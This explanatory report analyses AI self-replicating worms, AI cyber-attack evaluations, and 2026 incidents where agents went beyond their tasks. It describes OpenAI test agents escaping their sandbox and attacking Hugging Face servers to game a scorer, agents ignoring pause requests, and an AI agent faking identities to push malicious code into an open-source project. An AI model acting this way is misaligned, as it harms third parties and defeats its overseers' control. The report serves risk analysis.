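Universities, offices and small hosting firms own servers that are much smaller than a huge data centre but more powerful than a TV box. These servers have one or a few graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested whether a worm could use such servers. Their worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. They point out that over the past four years the industry has shipped millions of GPUs in the two classes they used.

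Researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, each time for seven days without human help. On average, it gained administrator access to about 23 machines and installed working copies of itself on about 20. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. Only 44% of the attempts to gain control succeeded, but other copies kept attacking the machines where earlier attempts had failed.

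In the main runs, all copies of the worm used a shared pool of GPUs so that the researchers could run several trials at once. Those runs therefore didn't test whether the worm could supply its own computing. In a separate test, the worm tried to install the model on a captured machine with its own GPU and start working from there, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Captured devices without a GPU, such as cameras, could send their requests to captured machines that had one.

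Guan and colleagues offer the best available answer to Lee's leash argument. They argue that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims supply the computing. Thickstun asked for evidence of self-copying in September, but such evidence from a laboratory network had been public since June.

The laboratory conditions strongly favoured the worm, however. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and no active defences were running. On a real network, the worm would have to find the vulnerable machines among many that weren't, and security software might detect it. The researchers also chose not to make the worm good at hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside appraisal, calls the result stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. Defenders could still block its routes by separating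 parts of a network, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and repairing flaws.

A real worm would also need enough GPUs within reach. Five of the 33 test machines counted as GPU hosts, a larger share than most households or small businesses would have. Owners of expensive GPUs tend to notice when someone else is using them. Such a worm looks more dangerous to companies and universities than to the internet as a whole.

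### How the tests have changed since 2024

Claims that AI "can now replicate itself" go back at least to December 2024. Researchers at Fudan University in China gave two open-weight models the tools to copy themselves and told them to do it. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that one model produced a working copy in five of ten trials and the other in nine of ten. The experiment mainly tested whether a model could install software, which is necessary for spreading but far from sufficient.

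In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute introduced a stricter test, RepliBench. Its 86 tasks cover four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing a copy on new computers and keeping it running there. The researchers tested five of the best models of the time and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although these abilities were "improving rapidly". The models were good at obtaining computing power, for instance through the websites of companies that rent it out, but weak at installing copies of themselves on it.

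According to AISI, a model that fails at the separate tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes them all might still fail to complete the whole process. Likewise, Anthropic's results from October make earlier failures less reassuring, but they don't show that a small model can complete the process.

By May 2026 researchers were testing the whole sequence, including the break-in. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that open-weight models could hack deliberately easy targets and copy themselves onto them, and that the best closed models did so considerably more often. One open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B, succeeded in a third of its attempts. The targets in the Guan study a month later were also deliberately easy.

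Since 2024, the question has shifted from whether a model can copy itself at all to whether a model small enough to run on poorly defended hardware can get past real defences, and whether it can do so quickly enough to matter.

### How fast a replicator could grow

Like any botnet, a replicator grows only if it infects devices faster than people clean them. Zhou and Freeman expect slow growth, with "a doubling time of days". If 1,000 devices were infected and the total doubled every three days despite the clean-up, it would reach just over a million in 30 days. Defenders would have much more time to react than they did to Slammer, which infected most of its targets within minutes. But if they first noticed the replicator after three weeks, it would already have 128,000 devices.

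Cleaning infected devices can change this completely. NDTV reports figures that Anthropic's researchers took from the clean-up of the Mirai botnet. Where internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% where nobody notified the customers. At a constant rate, that means about 16.5% and 9% of the remaining infections disappeared each day. The table applies these rates to three imaginary replicators.

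| Doubling time if nobody cleans | With 9% cleaned each day | With 16.5% cleaned each day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Doubles every 5 days | Doubles every 14 days |
| 5 days | Doubles every 16 days | Halves every 17 days |
| 8 days | Halves every 10 weeks | Halves every 7 days |

At the faster cleaning rate, any population of replicators that takes more than about four days to double would shrink. Anthropic's own estimates imply a similar doubling time. Tom's Hardware reports that, at the speed of the TV boxes, setting up inference on a new host would take an estimated 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. If every copy of Gemma made one more copy in that time and nothing else delayed it, the number of copies would double every three to six days. Quarantine might therefore greatly slow the spread or eliminate the replicator, depending on which end of that range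 is right.

Finding targets and breaking into them would also take time, and each new copy of Gemma would need 15 boxes. Steady doubling is also an assumption. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested grew roughly in a straight line at first, then slowed as it ran out of machines that were easy to infect. Quarantine works only where internet providers use it, so a replicator could shrink in countries where providers quarantine actively and keep growing elsewhere, then reinfect devices that people had cleaned.

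A replicator on weak hardware would also be fairly easy to notice. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes the traces it would leave, such as files of several gigabytes arriving on newly infected devices and traffic between machines that don't normally communicate. The replicator could spread more slowly to attract less attention, but that would give people more time to remove it. Better security rules would reduce the number of targets. The UK, for example, no longer allows manufacturers to sell connected devices with default passwords.

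### What a large botnet of small devices could do

Even a replicator that won this race would have less computing power than its size suggests. Anthropic estimated that a fleet as large as KimWolf, with about two million devices, could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B at 15 devices per copy. Their combined output would match that of roughly 40 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

Tom's Hardware finds this unimpressive and calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 years of agents' work, even at the fastest setup speed. That total is misleading on its own because a growing number of copies would share the work. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, 1,000 would become two million in about 33 days.

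Forty H100s are not negligible either. The fleet would produce about 52,000 tokens per second, or 43 per second for each of 1,200 agents, the number that used the message board in July. But nobody could combine the output that way, because each copy would still take 43 minutes to produce 1,000 tokens. Each copy would also be a much weaker model than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Such a fleet might be good at slow, repetitive work, like trying the same few weaknesses on millions of devices, but it could not keep up with engineers who were responding minute by minute.

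An attacker doesn't need to put a model on every device, though. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid in which ordinary code does the routine work and an AI model is used only when something unexpected happens. Most of the botnet could then be as light as Mirai, with a few more powerful machines running the model. This is probably the most practical design, and it avoids most of the hardware objection, but it also gives defenders fewer important machines to look for.

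Another possibility is to leave the model in a data centre and steal access to it. Anthropic calls this an API-based replicator, after the interfaces through which programs use commercial AI services. It would steal people's login details and use the model at their expense. It might also pay for its computing by selling its services on a freelancing site. Hamlen's point about criminals applies less here, because they would be using someone else's data centre. Lee's leash is strongest here, though, because the AI company can cut off a stolen account as soon as it notices.

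Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that self-replicating AI could take the form of a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a powerful hacking model that breaks into data centres, or a model that cheats people out of computing credits. Anthropic doesn't claim to know which is most likely. Only the data-centre version would come close to the speed and strength that Amodei's phrase "the entire internet" suggests, and Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate it.

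### The projection for the end of 2026

According to Anthropic's post, if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one with around 30 billion parameters could be capable enough to replicate on its own by the end of 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic expects small replicators that carry their own weights to follow soon afterwards.

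Anthropic based the date on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score for general ability. The method is reasonable for a rough estimate, since small models have tended to catch up with larger ones. But two models with the same general score can differ a lot at a particular job, and small models easily lose track during the long sequences of actions that replication requires. The projection also does not account for speed. A more capable model with 30 billion parameters would still need many TV boxes and run slowly on them.

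As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether any small model has met the projection. A convincing result would be a model with at most 30 billion parameters completing Anthropic's test across the network in most trials, without GLM-5.2 directing it.

By a looser standard, a small model fulfilled Anthropic's projection before Anthropic made it. Qwen 3.6-27B is under the size limit and had already hacked and copied itself in a third of its attempts in the May study. However, its targets were easy, and a model of that size is far too big to run on a single TV box. People who agree about what the models can do could therefore still disagree about whether the projection has come true. A more useful test is whether a small model can repeat the process from hardware it captured itself, with ordinary defences switched on.

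### How specialists responded

Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News that getting a small model to work on cheap televisions was no security crisis. He thought the post was an interesting technical paper with some "vendor exaggeration". Anthropic does have a commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models that compete with the open-weight ones in its experiments. The published limitations support Martin's main point, and nothing in the post amounts to a present emergency.

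Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, accepted that the tests took place in controlled conditions but still found them worrying, because a worm could improvise ways to hijack devices and there might be no single place to shut it down. The study by Guan and colleagues supports the concern about improvisation better than Anthropic's does, because their worm had to work out different attacks for different machines, while Anthropic's agent only had to use access that was already open.

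Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it made sense to treat the post as a hypothetical rather than a prediction. She considered the possibility worth studying after a summer of incidents with rogue agents, but said its likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". The experiments don't narrow this very wide range much, because they measure what models can do when researchers tell them to replicate, not how often a model or a criminal would try.

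### Shutting down parts of the internet

If a replicator did spread widely, governments might consider disconnecting parts of the internet to stop it. The research organisation RAND has analysed proposals for AI "kill switches". FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, says such proposals focus on disconnecting individual data centres and explicitly avoid a global shutdown. Disconnecting data centres would be a suitable response to a swarm like the one in July, whose models never left OpenAI's computers, but it would do little against copies spread across thousands of homes and offices.

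FutureSearch gives a 1% chance that, before 2028, several countries will deliberately shut down internet infrastructure in response to a catastrophe caused by AI. It argues mainly that a shutdown would be economically ruinous and technically complicated, and that the standard advice for cyberattacks is to isolate the affected networks. Governments shut down the internet hundreds of times a year, but nearly always within one country and for political control.

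The 1% forecast is for two unlikely events together, a catastrophe and then a shutdown, so it doesn't measure how likely a dangerous replicator is. It also looks out of date. FutureSearch calls a November 2025 espionage campaign the most significant cyber incident involving AI so far, which suggests that the forecast predates the news of the July attack.

An internet shutdown would keep a replicator from reaching new networks and would break up any copy whose parts communicated over the internet, but it wouldn't stop a copy running on a single GPU server or on several devices in the same building. During the shutdown, owners couldn't download repairs, and providers would struggle to tell customers what to do. Once the connections came back, the surviving copies could start spreading again.

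Quarantining infected customers avoids most of these problems because everyone else stays online and infected households can still reach instructions for cleaning their devices. It has also worked against Mirai, whereas nobody has tried a worldwide shutdown.

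## Whether AI attack skill is outrunning defence

In most of the self-replication tests, the target machines were easy to break into. A botnet on the scale Amodei fears would also need to break into better-secured systems, and its operators would have to find new ways in faster than people close the old ones. AI models became much better at attacking during 2026, but it is harder to tell whether they are getting ahead of defenders, because few tests include a defender who fights back.

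### A simulated company network

Much of the evidence comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test AI agents. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and tries to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The steps include exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing logins and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

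Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the route, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Several other models have since finished the route.

| Model | Result published | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
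| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 8 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 1 of 10 |

The May results are from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 shortly before. The Opus 5 result is from the blogger onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*, which takes it from Anthropic's documentation for that model. The Kimi K3 result is from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

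Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If a model succeeds three times in ten, its true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The difference between two and three successes therefore means almost nothing, and even the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The general direction is much clearer, since models from three companies can now finish a route that none could at the start of the year.

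Counting only complete attacks can also make progress look more sudden than it was. Suppose every step has the same chance of success and one failure ends the attempt. An agent with a 96.3% chance of success at each step would finish all 32 steps about 30% of the time, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish about 60% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, but a small gain in reliability can still lead to many more complete attacks.

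The simulation has few defences. Nobody watches for intruders, there is none of the software that companies use to detect and stop them, and an agent isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. The simulation was also built with a working route to the database, which a real network might not have. The same arithmetic suggests that if a defence blocked one step in ten, an agent that now finishes 60% of the time would finish only about 2% of the time. The drop would be much smaller if the agent could find a way around the defence, but the tests don't measure how often it could.

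AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that its performance against well-defended ones was uncertain. AISI had not tested it on any hardened networks, yet Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that it can't reliably attack them.

AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. The early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems and never finished, while the newer version finished 3 of 10 attempts. This partly supports the worry that agents could reach power stations or waterworks, but Cooling Tower also lacks active defences.

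### How long a task AI can manage

AISI also measures a model's cyber "time horizon", the length of hacking task at which it would succeed 80% of the time. A task's length is the time it would take a human expert. Researchers timed experts on more than a third of the self-contained tasks they gave models, and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the best models' results over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

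Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI has no tasks hard enough to show where these models begin to fail.

The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving one out changes it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks in general imply a similar figure of 4.2 months. But the long end of the scale has only six tasks, and AISI has timed human experts on few of them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

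AISI did not say whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its list of posts showed no newer doubling estimate on 25 November 2026. A July post on the list reports that models cheated in all of AISI's cyber evaluations. A model that finds an unintended shortcut may score higher than its hacking skill warrants, though the ability to find shortcuts would also help a real attacker.

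*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. Irregular plants no flaws in these products and prepares no route to a solution. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved 86 of the challenges, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

Irregular groups the challenges by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" group. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human predictions of difficulty seem to be a poor guide to which challenges an AI can solve. Irregular also says that Astra had no success against "fully hardened targets". The company did the work with OpenAI, but the results don't support calling the model harmless.

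### From a flaw to a working attack

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This is the company's own count of what its product found, and it doesn't show what matters for defence, which is how many of the flaws outsiders have confirmed and how many developers have fixed.

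In a smaller case with a clearer outcome, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 50 categories of crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, patched the vulnerabilities in version 148.

An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, a program or piece of data that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. Anthropic and Mozilla used the Firefox crashes to test how well AI models write exploits. onyxdigital reports that Claude Opus 4.8 produced working exploits in 8.8% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Anthropic gives a rate of 98% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in its assessment of that model. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which isolates a compromised web page from the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's machine.

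Success rates are much lower when the model has to find the flaws itself. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5.1 to find flaws in fully patched open-source programs, using roughly 830 starting points where crashes were known to be possible. The model found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, but it gained full control over what the program did next on only 17 targets, or about 2%. So far, AI seems far more dependable at exploiting flaws somebody has already found than at producing complete attacks from new ones.

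Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts at OpenAI, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. OpenAI therefore classified the model as "Critical", the top level of cyber danger in its safety policy.

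OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with Irregular's finding of no success against fully hardened targets. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, and experts led OpenAI's tests, which could have made a large difference. Either way, AI has now broken through the sandbox, a barrier that Anthropic left out of its Firefox test.

Researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help make a worm, a program that spreads by itself, for the messaging app WeChat. This is evidence of what skilled people can do with AI, but weaker evidence of what AI agents could do alone.

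### What defenders get from the same models

A model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner, who usually has better access. Owners can give a model their source code, the version that programmers write and read, while attackers often have only the compiled version, which is much harder to study. Anthropic uses this difference when deciding what to allow, so the public versions of its recent models will search source code for flaws, but their safeguards are meant to block the same search in compiled programs.

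In July, AISI reported an exercise in which several leading models looked for weaknesses in its own research platform. AISI says every model found something worth fixing, and it expects that any recent model would be useful to defenders. However, a basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the models' activity as a security event. The UK government is also exploring the use of frontier models across its own cyber defences, according to its case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

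Developers can give defenders a head start by controlling who uses the strongest models. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to selected defenders and makers of critical software. The public gets Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards, under the name Fable 5.1. When the safeguards detect a suspicious cybersecurity request, a weaker model usually answers instead.

Outside testers found similar safeguards on Opus 5 hard to get around. Anthropic says one company spent about 100 hours trying and completed a single forbidden task, using a method that probably wouldn't work on others. A second company spent around 16 hours and completed none. Anthropic says getting around such safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. A criminal group or a state could spend far longer than 100 hours trying.

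Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove safeguards like these, so they offer little protection. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The head start therefore lasts only until open-weight models catch up.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Kimi K3, which came out later, fits this estimate. It averaged 17 steps in The Last Ones, about as many as Opus 4.6, a closed model released five months earlier. It was much further behind at writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and it never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run arbitrary code. The most capable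 models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because it made its estimate before any open-weight model had matched the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### The race between repair and attack

Large software companies can repair a flaw within a few months, as Mozilla did. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and SQL Slammer spread through computers whose owners had not installed an available one. Gulf News reported that hospitals, schools and water systems can need years to patch, so a head start of 4 to 7 months is nearly useless to them.

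Publishing a patch can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. The test on V8 imitates this by giving the model both the vulnerable software and the patch. Mythos 5.1 produced a complete exploit in 222 of 410 runs, according to Anthropic. If AI shortens the time between a patch and a working attack, everyone has less time to install the patch.

The effect of building exploits faster depends on how quickly owners patch their machines. Suppose the owners of one product update half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, half the machines are still vulnerable when the attack begins. If AI cuts that to 3 days, 93% are still vulnerable. Suppose instead that the product is an old router, patched so slowly that the number of vulnerable machines halves only once a year. About 94% are still vulnerable after 30 days and 99%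 after 3 days, so building the exploit faster makes hardly any difference.

AI's speed may therefore do the most harm to organisations that used to patch just before attackers had a working exploit. The neglected devices in botnets like KimWolf were open to attack long before AI could write exploits. For those devices, it matters more whether AI can find and exploit many different weaknesses cheaply than whether it can exploit a weakness within days of a patch.

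Some figures on actual break-ins suggest that patching is becoming more important. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) cites Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, which covered more than 22,000 confirmed cases. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of cases and by using stolen logins in 13%. Exploits had overtaken stolen logins as the most common way in, though the figures don't show that AI caused the change. More than half of the breaches began in some other way, and faster patching alone would not have prevented those.

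Poor basic security still gives attackers plenty of opportunities. When Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests, they used simple weaknesses such as bad passwords and pages that should not have been public. According to onyxdigital, Anthropic said its models had not found or exploited any complex vulnerabilities. Simple weaknesses like these can be fixed without advanced AI, but somebody in each organisation has to do it.

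Defenders can also use AI to write and test repairs faster. But they have to avoid breaking the software, while an attacker can usually fail and try again. A hospital that delays an update until it has checked its equipment may be acting sensibly, even though the delay gives attackers more time.

### Entering one network, entering many and keeping them

A takeover of much of the internet would require agents to break into a network, repeat this across a huge variety of networks, and keep control while engineers tried to remove them. The published tests measure some of these abilities much more thoroughly than others.

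These tests provide the most evidence about attacks on a single network, though different tests cover different stages of an attack. AISI's simulations begin after the attacker has gained access, so they measure what an agent can do once inside. The exploit tests measure some of the skills needed to get in. An agent that does well on both could probably break into a small company with weak security, but it might well fail against a closely monitored carrier.

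FrontierCyber comes closest to measuring attacks on many different systems, because its targets are varied real products. Astra succeeded at 86 of 226 challenges, which suggests that diversity alone is not reliable protection. But the agent failed at most of the challenges, and it worked on each one separately, with a defined goal. The evaluation did not test whether it could move from one product to the next across thousands of organisations.

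Shared software could make that task easier. According to Irregular, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and exploited it to run commands on the server. The flaw affected several release lines, including the latest. An attacker who found a flaw like this could break into many unrelated organisations at once, provided their database servers were reachable over the network.

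Cost is unlikely to be much protection. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. At $85 each, one attempt on each of the internet's roughly 84,000 autonomous systems would cost about $7 million, which a state or a large criminal group could pay. Most attempts would probably fail, since neither Opus model had finished even the undefended simulation and many real networks are far larger. But an attacker who needs only the weakest few per cent of networks might still consider the attempts worth the money.

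The evidence is thinnest on whether agents could keep control of systems they had taken over. Astra scored 52% on Irregular's tests of evasion, the ability to avoid detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its average success rate on long, multi-stage attacks more than doubled, from 27% to 59%. Agents are therefore getting much better at completing attacks, but not noticeably better at hiding them. AISI's experience with its alerting system suggests that some targets wouldn't notice the attacks anyway.

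Anthropic's more dangerous tier of cyber ability is for models that could run entire operations by themselves, develop new kinds of attack and adapt in order to persist. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in the tier below because it has seen no new kinds of attack from the model, but says the model is getting closer to the higher tier.

In spring 2026 AISI said it would build simulations with active monitoring and real-time response. These would show whether an agent can get past defenders during an attack. To measure whether it can keep control of a network afterwards, engineers would have to spend days or weeks patching, resetting and isolating machines while the agent tried to get back in. They would also need to do this on many kinds of equipment, since an agent that can keep control of a neglected camera may lose a company's server within the hour.

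## Who or what would start such an attack

An AI that could seize millions of devices will do so only if something triggers it. Agents might go beyond their instructions, people might order the attack, or an attack on a small target might do far more damage than intended. The best evidence on agents that exceed their instructions comes from the July attack on Hugging Face, because investigators could read what the agents wrote to themselves and to each other during the attack.

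### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each of its 898 tasks asks an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks may have no solution.

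OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its filters against hacking switched off. The test also lacked the monitoring and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its public products. The agents got out of the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software inside it.

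On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a message asking other agents for help. Three hours later, 53 agents were using the message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

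The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They tried to get records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, that might help them fool it. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet. The next day, after the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, hundreds of others stopped their other work and joined in.

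This effort was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets, and said the company's published software was clean. Developers elsewhere download and run these files, so tampering with them could have spread the attack to many other organisations. The disclosure came out only days after the attack, when the company was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data. OpenAI says its own products and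 customer data were unaffected.

The attack faded partly by luck. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some unrelated process probably shut them down. So activity had already dropped when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Nobody knows how far the full group would have got if it had kept running.

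Other agents kept attacking OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator access to one cluster of machines. A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model.

### Whether the agents went rogue

In the METR and Redwood investigators' reading, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer. An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted task solutions or records of other attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. (An agent could have several motives.)

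The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Many agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether the attack was ethical, but very few refrained. One agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

Amodei called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective". The strongest evidence for this is that some agents ended their own runs to carry out experiments that might help the others. One got permission to do so only if it accepted "permadeath". But several of these volunteers believed they had already ruined their chances of passing, so they had little to lose. Another agent deleted its experiment because the risk to its score was too high. Agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and a few refused to take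 part in the attack.

The agents were willing to help each other, but "fanatically devoted" seems too strong. One of the leading coordinators appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face once it became clear that the company's systems were unrelated to its task, which doesn't look like a desire for control for its own sake. However, 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in acquiring shared computers or logins. More computers and access are useful for almost any task, so agents could start collecting machines without any ambition to take over the internet.

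Vishal Misra says in the article Gulf News carried that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". OpenAI's findings support much of this. It had trained the research model to persist and collaborate, and it found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. The training process then rewarded some of it. But agents in ExploitGym were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and nobody at OpenAI wanted them to attack another company. Misra explains where the misalignment came from, but knowing its origin doesn't make it less dangerous.

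Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade attributed the attack to negligence, and there is a lot of evidence for that too. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the company wasn't using such monitoring on these tests.

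Negligence explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they attacked. Nor does it mean they lacked skill, since they found and used several previously unknown flaws. Misra and Guerrero-Saade could both be right, and OpenAI blames both the model's training and gaps in the safeguards. The agents were "rogue" in the sense that they broke the limits of their task, but the word is misleading if it suggests that they had abandoned the task for a plan of their own.

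The investigation has limits that affect all these interpretations. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. They warn that it often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removals. Most importantly for the question of a takeover, their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

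### Two British tests

A similar incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), less than two weeks after the attack ended, suggests that carelessness at OpenAI was not the whole explanation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations.

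In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

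Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents therefore didn't escape from anything. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some they couldn't, but didn't explain what they could do on the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

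Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave, even in the same exercise, because most of the actions were part of one agent's long campaign, and later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one left.

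AISI's second test took place entirely in simulation, so the agents could not harm anyone outside it. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had requested more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services that they trust.)

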